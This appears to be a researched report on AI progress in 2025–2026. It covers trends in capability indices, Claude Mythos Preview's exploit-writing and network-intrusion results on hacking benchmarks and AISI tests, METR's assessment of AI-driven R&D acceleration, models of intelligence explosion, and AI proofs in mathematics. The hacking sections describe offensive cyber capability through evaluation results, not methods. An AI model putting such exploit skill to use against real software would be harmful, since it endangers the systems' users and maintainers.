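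Some forecasters expected too much of reasoning models. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing reasonable arguments that a rapid scale-up of reinforcement learning could bring an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon that month was a little over two hours on METR's original tasks. ryan_greenblatt concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

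People noticed the break in the trend before they could confirm it. METR's original paper said that the trend might have accelerated since 2024, but it had data on only a few models. Epoch AI's test came nineteen months after o1-preview. By then, Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks about eighteen times as long as o1 could.

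## Claude Mythos Preview and hacking skill in 2026

On 7 April 2026, two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it did not plan to offer to the general public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) calls it "a leap" in hacking skill. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

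Anthropic feared that attackers would use the same skill, so it gave access only to about fifty organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use to find and repair flaws before others found them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company's formal safety policy did not require this restriction.

To attack software through a flaw, a hacker has to find the flaw and then write an exploit, which uses the flaw to make the software do something it should forbid, such as running the hacker's commands. Anthropic claimed a leap in both skills, but the public evidence is much stronger for writing exploits.

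### Seven months ahead at writing exploits

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploits, into one index using a version of the ECI's method. Scores had risen roughly linearly since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap slightly, but Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at exploits.

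Much of the lead comes from a few very hard benchmarks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on two of them. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Mythos Preview took full control of that component in 21 of the 41 cases, while no other model did so in any of them under the same conditions. ExploitGym has 898 flaws from a wider range of software. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them as intended, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

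Part of this gap is a threshold effect, because an exploit works only if every step in a series succeeds. Anthropic published results from ExploitBench and a test on the Firefox browser, both of which also give credit for partial progress. The results include two smaller models that Anthropic released in the weeks after it announced Mythos Preview.

| Result | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
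|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: average score out of 16 | 3.66 | 5.45 | 9.90 |
| Firefox: at least partial success | 35.2% | 68.8% | 86.8% |
| Firefox: full exploit | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |

On the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 was 18 percentage points behind Mythos Preview when partial success counted, and 62 points behind when only full exploits counted. Epoch AI's index corrects for much of this scoring effect, and the seven-month lead remains.

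### An early version and saturated tests

At first many people saw no jump. *How good is Mythos?* found Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 tied on every evaluation then available. One reason was that some testers had received a version of Mythos Preview from partway through its development. Epoch AI agrees that this version was very close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger.

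The other reason was benchmark saturation. On CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce known flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.8 scored 79%. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the tasks have descriptions too vague to solve and suspects that the highest achievable score is below 95%. According to Cheng and colleagues, no public benchmark was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview's exploits when Anthropic announced it. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which could show the size of the jump, appeared over the following month.

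The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both versions on simulated company networks. Taking over the first network, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the early version was the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6, so the gap was again smaller when partial progress counted. The early version could not complete "Cooling Tower", a harder network that includes industrial equipment.

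The April version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* GPT-5.5 and the early version each completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could be partly luck, but no model had completed the Cooling Tower network before.

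AISI also estimates time horizons for hacking tasks, at a success rate of 80%. In November 2025 it estimated that these were doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later scored well above that trend. AISI cannot tell how far above, because Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take people eight hours or more. It also cannot tell whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

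The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access.

### Finding flaws

The most dramatic evidence about finding flaws comes from public records of software vulnerabilities. Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations and found 142% more in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May.

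This increase coincided with Anthropic's $100 million of free use, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they searched much harder. Earlier models could already find many flaws. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, after Claude had found more than 500 in other well-tested software. The startup AISLE says that some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to advertise Mythos Preview. But recognising a flaw in a given piece of code is probably easier than finding it in a large program.

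The best before-and-after comparison comes from Firefox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* compares that total with the 22 fixes from Mozilla's earlier scan with Opus 4.6. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin looked at all Firefox security fixes, which rose from about 25 a month in 2025 to about 65 in February and March 2026 and 423 in April. Mozilla also built better search tools around the models during this period, and Wiblin thinks both the tools and the new model had large effects.

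The opposite case is curl, a widely used program for transferring data and one of the most heavily checked pieces of software in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that those tools were already very good. But if the tools had removed nearly every flaw, even a far better model would have found little, so curl, like a saturated benchmark, may not show how much better a new model is.

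A fixed set of targets avoids some of these problems. Anthropic's internal test uses about 830 targets from open-source software, and a model must find a flaw in each without specific clues. Mythos Preview triggered at least a crash on 76.7% of the targets, while Opus 4.8 did so on 38.5%. Epoch AI gives Opus 4.8's success rate as 61.5%, but it appears to have mistakenly used the failure rate from Anthropic's results. With the 38.5% figure, the test suggests a large gain in finding flaws as well. However, Anthropic designed and ran the test, and nobody has published an equivalent independent one.

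Mythos Preview's practical advantage may lie partly in how well it assesses the possible flaws it finds. Epoch AI notes that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious. Its skill at writing exploits also helps, since an exploit is one way to confirm that a flaw is real, and this leaves human experts with less to check.

### Five months ahead on Anthropic's general index

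Mythos Preview also departed from the trend in general capability. Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, which includes many private benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's public ones. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a straight line to its eight leading models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it:

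5.8 ÷ 13.6 = 0.43 years, or about 5 months

Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. It was 1.0 point above the line:

1.0 ÷ 13.6 = 0.07 years, or a little under one month

The five-month figure is quite uncertain. Anthropic acknowledges that few of its benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well. It later published a 95% confidence interval for the model's successor, Claude Mythos 5, which extends about four points either way, equivalent to three and a half months of progress at the old rate.

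Anthropic also estimated how much its progress had sped up by dividing the slope of the latest part of the trend by the slope of the earlier part. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where Anthropic placed the break between the two parts. *Over eight months of progress in two* takes its title from the highest ratio multiplied by the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. But it also estimates from Anthropic's chart that the gain was about 8 points, or roughly six months of progress at the earlier rate. Since two months had passed, that estimate puts the model about four months ahead, close to the result above.

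Opus 4.7 was not well above the trend line, which suggests that Mythos Preview's gains did not come from a new training method that improved all of Anthropic's models. The blogger Zvi (thezvi), in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, concludes that Mythos Preview is above the trend because it is larger. Leaked information described a new class of models larger than the Opus series, and Anthropic set the price of Mythos Preview for partners at about five times the Opus price. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to advances that human researchers made without much help from AI, but it keeps the details secret. These explanations could both be true if, for example, the researchers learned how to make good use of a larger model.

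Greater size alone had improved GPT-4.5 only a little a year earlier, so a larger model may produce a jump only when the developer can also train it with the best current methods.

This kind of jump resembles that of the steamship Great Eastern. An outsider who knew that Anthropic was training a much larger model could have expected it to exceed the company's usual trend, but the public had little such information. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that training took about 10²⁷ calculations, roughly in line with the industry's long-term trend in computing power. If so, Mythos Preview was ahead of trend in capability but not in the computing power used to train it.

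### The sceptics' case

In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus wrote in April that the model was probably less dangerous than Anthropic's account suggested. Outsiders could not try it, and a cybersecurity expert quoted in the piece found it unclear what part people had played in the discoveries. Marcus added that a model can do harm without being generally intelligent, and praised Anthropic's restraint.

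*Against credulous AI hype* objects to the Firefox results because the test left out some of the browser's most important defences and nearly all of the model's full successes relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla has since repaired. The objection is fair for that test, but it applies much less to ExploitBench, where standard defences were switched on and Mythos Preview succeeded with 21 separate flaws. The researchers who created ExploitBench also checked Anthropic's results. Their check and AISI's tests largely answer the complaint that the public had only Anthropic's word to rely on.

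Sceptics also pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which seemed about as capable, and no catastrophe followed. Wiblin considers this weak evidence, since safeguards may have worked, attackers may have been slow to adapt, and many break-ins go unnoticed. Wiblin still saw a 50% chance that people had overstated Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, and withdrew an earlier description of it as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth".

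Wiblin's main reply is that steady progress on a chart can still have a sudden practical effect. On ExploitBench, a model that completes a third of the steps is little use to an attacker without expert knowledge, but one that completes all of them half the time can replace the expert. On the old trend, other models would have crossed that threshold by about November 2026. Mythos Preview brought the problem forward by seven months, which matters a great deal if repairing the world's software takes longer than that.

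### Whether later models returned to the trend

For the first few months, the evidence favoured a one-off jump. In May, Opus 4.8 was also on Anthropic's earlier trend line and far worse at hacking than Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at hacking. On CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks, Mythos 5 had a success rate of 37%, compared with 29% for Mythos Preview and 17% for Opus 4.8.

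In July, Anthropic scored Claude Opus 5 at 162.1 points on the general index, compared with 161.3 for Mythos 5, and described it as the first Opus model to score above the trend. At the old rate of 13.6 points a year, models would not have reached even the level of Mythos Preview until about September. If size alone explained the earlier lead, Opus 5 should have been on the trend line like Opus 4.7 and 4.8, unless it was larger than they were.

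Opus 5's hacking results rose much more sharply than its general score. In Anthropic's July tests on ExploitBench, it produced 99 full exploits, compared with 2 for Opus 4.8 and 132 for Mythos 5. Anthropic had not deliberately trained Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks and believes the skill came from general improvement. On the internal test of finding flaws, Opus 5 scored on 79.4% of the targets, almost the same as Mythos 5, but produced fewer complete exploits. The Opus series had therefore crossed roughly the same threshold about three months after Mythos Preview.

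Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that models as capable as Mythos Preview would become widely available in six to twelve months. Opus 5 came close to that level sooner, although Anthropic blocked most users from writing exploits with it. In October the company began offering its strongest hacking model, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who pass its checks. Anthropic reports that this model at least matches Mythos 5 on the company's hacking tests and substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of them.

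By July, Anthropic's best models were still above the old trend line. A lasting jump in level could explain their scores, but so could a faster rate of progress. Anthropic sees no further change in slope at Opus 5, and that model's confidence interval, which covers about four months of progress in either direction, is too wide to distinguish the two explanations. Anthropic's progress has been faster since October 2025, before Mythos Preview existed, which is a reason to take the faster-rate explanation seriously.

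## Anthropic's faster progress since October 2025, and AI's part in it

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let staff from METR, an outside organisation, study its internal data on how it builds its models. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably came from using AI to do the research. It is quite unsure of the twofold estimate, and would not be surprised if progress were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

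The investigators had unusual access, which according to thezvi included test scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, the history of Anthropic's training efficiency, its computing power by type of work and its spending on AI agents. They also held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic refused a few of their data requests, according to The Indian Express.

Outsiders can check little of this. The full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In an explanation reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.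 METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, and acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

Seeing the evidence might not settle the matter either. According to METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to make sense of it as a whole.

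### An index rising 1.9 times as fast

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the index on which Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of trend. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) gives the recent trend on METR's chart as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before that. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress in the past year "as they did between October 2023 and October 2025".

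Anthropic's own estimate of the speed-up had risen from 1.5 or more in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. These models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October.

METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods and other sets of benchmarks and models, and almost every version gave a figure of about two. Rodriguez thinks the strongest objection comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that Mythos Preview came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast. His figure is outside METR's confidence interval, but that interval covers the error in fitting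 a particular curve, not the choice of curve. dprkay also combines a jump at Mythos Preview with a steeper line, and gets 1.63. Both readings still include a trend break, though a smaller one than METR's.

The index also consists mostly of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in ordinary work. Naam argues that benchmark results are well ahead of real use, but could not test this for Anthropic because the company has not published detailed internal data, as OpenAI has. METR says the index has sometimes understated real effects too. For example, mathematics scores have not started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

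Anthropic's safety policy calls for stronger security and closer monitoring of its AI development once AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one, a threshold close to METR's estimate. In August the company reported a speed-up of less than two. METR calculated 1.97 from the private data, and according to a later filing for Anthropic's stock-market listing, the company had crossed the threshold. The measure's interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, is too wide to show when that happened. The measure also lags, as METR (2026) had pointed out in July, because gains show up in the index only after a company has built a model that contains them.

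### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though it stresses that this is very uncertain. If the pace is now 1.9 times what it was, the simplest reading is that AI contributed about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase and everything else about 0.2.

METR is confident, though, that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the doubling in Anthropic's pace. Anthropic uses more computing power for training every year, as it did before October 2025. Computing power that triples every year contributes a steady gain to each year's progress, so it would have had to start growing faster to explain a doubling of the pace.

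A hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up, but METR doubts that any of them could have kept it going for a year. It thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. But if AI's help grew all year while the index rose in a fairly straight line, the other causes must have faded at about the same rate. That would be a coincidence, though a possible one, since the benefit of a breakthrough can wear off. METR also saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen again, which fits growing help from AI better.

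The evidence METR could publish for AI's role is suggestive. The speed-up began around the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help. Researchers said in interviews that they now try many more ideas because Claude can test them. In early 2026, Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research work from start to finish, according to the company's figures. By August it did about a quarter, under human supervision. METR was told that most of the benefit still comes from AI assisting people.

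Staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These answers came from informal polls, and METR treats them as very weak evidence. In METR's own 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated AI's effect on researchers' output from the amount of code that Anthropic produces. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors added eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that coding takes half of a researcher's time and that AI helps with nothing else. Under a standard economic model, the researcher's total output would then be 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times its earlier level.

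The answer depends more on whether the new code is as useful as the old than on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. AI tends to write more lines for the same function, and people now write programs they would never have bothered with before. How well code substitutes for other work hardly matters, surprisingly. If it is a poor substitute, researchers would have moved their time elsewhere, so AI must have made coding enormously faster to produce eight times as much, and that would have freed a great deal of time for everything else. Kwa settled on a gain of about 2.5, though some METR colleagues disagreed.

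Research also needs computing power, which AI assistants do not supply. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that the research speedup equals the gain in labour raised to the power 0.55. A 2.5-fold gain per researcher would then make research as a whole about 1.7 times as fast, roughly the effect that METR attributes to AI. The 12-fold gain that staff reported would make it almost four times as fast, well above anything in the index.

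### A late start in reasoning training

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* proposes a rival explanation, that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models began improving faster at different times. OpenAI's did so at the 2024 trend break, which Epoch AI measures as a change from 6 ECI points a year to 14. OpenAI led the field then, so for a while the industry's trend was almost the same as OpenAI's. Anthropic's models did not begin improving faster until late 2025, and that change is visible in the public ECI without any unreleased models.

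On this account, each company's pace suddenly doubled once and then stayed roughly constant. Nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. The usual explanation is large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up a year later may have the same cause. If AI assistance had doubled the pace of the whole frontier again, the ECI should now be rising by 24 to 28 points a year, but nostalgebraist sees no sign of that.

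METR's findings are compatible with this explanation. METR says its estimate may be too high, in part because Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before October 2025. The speed-up also looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with those of rivals, which could mean that Anthropic was catching up. However, Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and ended up convinced. The timing also counts slightly against nostalgebraist's explanation. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so it would have had to know the method for months before using it on a large scale.

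The most direct way to decide between the explanations would be to look at how much reinforcement learning Anthropic did, and when. A steep increase in the autumn of 2025 would support nostalgebraist's explanation. Outside readers can't rule this out from METR's finding about computing power, because reinforcement learning can grow tenfold from a small base while total computing power hardly changes. METR could have checked using its figures for separate kinds of training, but the public doesn't have those figures.

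Progress in pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) is a cleaner test, because AI that helps with research in general should speed it up, while a late start in reinforcement learning would not. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity (a measure of how badly they predict text) has improved over time, and has asked other companies to do the same. A similar series from Anthropic would show whether its pretraining also began improving faster after October 2025.

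The coming year's scores will also help tell these explanations apart. After a one-off change in training, the index should keep rising in a straight line, or flatten once reinforcement learning takes up much of the available computing power. Growing help from AI should make the line curve upwards. OpenAI is a useful comparison because reasoning models have already sped up its progress. If its pace doubles again, a late start on those models cannot be the reason.

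The two explanations can also be combined. Reasoning training may have started Anthropic's speed-up, when its AI assistants were weakest, and better assistants may have kept it going. That fits METR's view of late 2025 and is probably the best reading of the public evidence. It is much harder to tell how much of today's pace depends on the assistants.

### When feedback accelerates

Even if AI did double the pace of research, the pace will keep rising only if each improvement in AI speeds up research more than the added difficulty of the next improvement slows it down.

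A simple model makes this precise. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Software efficiency is the amount of research that this hardware can do in a given time, and r is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. The time between doublings then follows in four steps:

1. One doubling of efficiency needs 1/r doublings of the total effort so far, which means multiplying that total by 2^(1/r).
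2. Since the total grows by this factor each time, each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last.
3. After each doubling, the same hardware does research twice as fast.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

This factor is about 0.79 when r is 1.5 and 1.35 when r is 0.7. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes a year.

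| Doubling | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 9.5 | 12 | 16 |
| Third | 7.6 | 12 | 22 |
| Fourth | 6.0 | 12 | 29 |
| Fifth | 4.8 | 12 | 39 |

With r at 0.7, AI still does all the research and keeps improving, but progress slows. With r at 1.5, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would take only 58 months in total. In reality, some physical limit would stop the process before then.

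This explosive growth is continuous, because efficiency passes through every level as it rises. But people outside the company see only the models it releases. If it releases one every six months, the first is about 39% more efficient than its predecessor. The model released after 48 months is four times as efficient as the one before, and the next is more than fourteen times as efficient as that. Someone who expected the pace of the previous six months to continue would find this last model about five and a half months ahead of trend. By that measure it is a jump, even though efficiency grew continuously inside the company.

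Anthropic's record does not yet show growth of this kind. Steady doubling appears as a straight line on the ECI, and an r above 1 with fixed hardware would make that line bend upwards continually. Anthropic's line bent once, in October 2025, and was straight afterwards, which is a single trend break. METR has reported signs that some growth rates have risen further, which are more relevant, but they are recent and the details are not public.

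### Tadepalli's two conditions for lasting acceleration

The simple model assumes that AI does all the research, but at Anthropic people still do much of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two ways in which better AI can help. More capable AI can do a larger share of research tasks, while more efficient AI produces more research per unit of computing power on the tasks it can already do. The distinction matters because even a huge number of weak researchers cannot replace one excellent one.

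Progress in efficiency and progress in capability each have their own version of r. The lower of the two determines the rate of progress in the long run, so acceleration sustains itself only if both are above 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same computing power over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli estimated the return on capability from METR's time horizons and the range of research task lengths, and took the return on efficiency mainly from earlier studies. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). In simulations that varied each input according to its uncertainty, a self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of cases. Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of them.

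The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten. A self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The 49% also includes very gradual accelerations. In the simple model above, with an r of 1.07, each doubling would take about 4% less time than the one before. If the first doubling took a year, it would be about eleven years before a doubling took six months. An r of 2 would produce a sudden leap, but an r just above 1 would not come close.

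Tadepalli's model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers. It leaves out possible shortages of computing power for training models or for the experiments that the AI researchers design. METR looked for such bottlenecks at Anthropic and found no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithmic ideas would prevent further progress within twelve months. But METR has little confidence in this finding because its view changed several times as more information arrived, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

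Tadepalli's 49% has no date and does not require AI to reach any particular level. Some people alarmed by METR's report have made more specific forecasts. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and now sees the report as strong evidence that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could arrive within one to two years. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gives superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year. Both are extrapolating from about twelve months of faster progress whose cause is disputed.

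### Unreleased models and the public record

The public sees a company's progress after a delay. According to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably lost the company much of its lead.

A change in the delay between finishing a model and releasing it can create an apparent jump in progress. If a company releases every model four months after finishing it, the public sees the same curve four months late, and progress looks no more abrupt. But suppose the company improves by 29 points a year and then releases one model as soon as it is finished. That model will be about 10 points above the public trend, or four months ahead of it, although the company's own pace has not changed. At Anthropic's pace before October 2025, a 10-point gain would have taken nearly eight months.

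A constant delay becomes more serious when progress speeds up. At 15 points a year, a company whose internal models are four months ahead of its public ones has a lead of 5 points. At 29 points a year, the same four months give it a lead of almost 10. Outsiders would also learn four months late that progress had sped up.

Anthropic's internal lead was sometimes smaller in 2026. dprkay found that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 each had the same date on METR's chart as a public model and scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, about three weeks of progress at the new rate. dprkay suspects that the two models in each pair came from the same underlying model. Model 4 scored much better, and dprkay assumes that it belongs to the larger Mythos class. The public could experience a lead like Model 4's as a jump on the day the model is released.

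In late November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research to make later models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at every frontier company. Models 2, 3 and 4 finished training one or two months apart, so a wait of 60 to 90 days could prevent one model from helping to build the next. A 14-day wait would interrupt the work much less. techtrenches.dev objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it follows the rule or whether a project counts as safety work.

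## Mathematics in 2026: from competition problems to famous open ones

METR found no large speed-up in AI's mathematics scores, but AI's most famous results of 2026 were in mathematics. In about two years, AI went from competition problems for school students to the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians widely regarded as the most important open problem in their field.

### From competitions to open problems

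Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three hard competition problems in 2024, though Scientific American reports that its methods took more than a year to appear in a journal. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 began to do well on even the hardest AIME problems. In *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026), Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, remembers this as the moment when people who had done such contests saw that everything was about to change. AI systems earned gold-medal scores at the IMO in July 2025.

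The first open problems that AI solved were mostly minor ones left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, solved one with a ChatGPT subscription. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n dots can be exactly one unit apart. According to Futurism, OpenAI called it the first prominent open problem that AI had solved autonomously, but over 150 mathematics experts later warned governments not to "believe the hype" about such claims.

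A result related to the Riemann hypothesis came in August. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) govern how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. It states that all the zeros, apart from some that follow a simple known pattern, lie on a single line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove this, but showed that at least 67.2% of those zeros are on the line, up from the 41.6% proved previously. Jared Sumner, the employee who ran the attempt, is not a mathematician and mostly told Claude to keep going, according to MindStudio.

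On this narrow measure, the jump was enormous. Norman Levinson proved in 1974 that at least a third of the zeros lie on the line, and mathematicians took until 2020 to raise that to 41.6%. At that rate, Claude's gain would have taken about 140 years. As with the telegraph, the figure is so large partly because earlier progress was slow.

### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, treating a fluid as continuous rather than as a collection of molecules. Nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time. The question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that a flow can do this. The proof describes a vortex that spirals inwards, becoming thinner and faster, while a smooth outside force acts on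 the fluid.

The agents found the proof themselves, but staff steered the search. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes what they did:

1. They asked some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth, and other groups to prove the opposite.
2. They also set easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.
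3. They then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution.
4. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.

People had also done much of the groundwork. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to stack infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. Their method needed an outside force that was not smooth, so it did not solve the prize problem. The remaining step was to make the force smooth.

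OpenAI began its work after hearing rumours that somebody had solved a Millennium problem. The rumours concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who were using AI on closely related questions. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying the pair's unusual approach. OpenAI denies having seen their work, but can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge published a stronger result that involves no outside force.

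### The Riemann hypothesis

The pace increased in the autumn. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function.

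Alpöge, an expert in the field, guided this work much more closely than Sumner had guided the August attempt. Mathematicians had already proved a counterpart of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials play the role of whole numbers. One proof, by Stepanov, uses the fact that a polynomial can be zero several times over at the same point, which you can detect by differentiating it. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, because nobody knows how to differentiate them in a comparable way.

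thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how they got round this. Alpöge had planned to combine two ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and led Claude to a similar situation in the real one. Claude then worked out how to imitate Stepanov's repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum of length X, it proposed a chain of length √X. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

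The table compares the computation behind these results.

| Result | Announced | Agents | Output tokens | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of zeta zeros on the line | 10 August | 60 | 31 million | – |
| Euler equations, no outside force | 8 September | nearly 100 | – | about 50 hours |
| Navier–Stokes, smooth outside force | 8 September | about 10,000 | 130 billion | 88 hours, plus 17 to write it in Lean |
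| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | undisclosed | undisclosed | up to six weeks |

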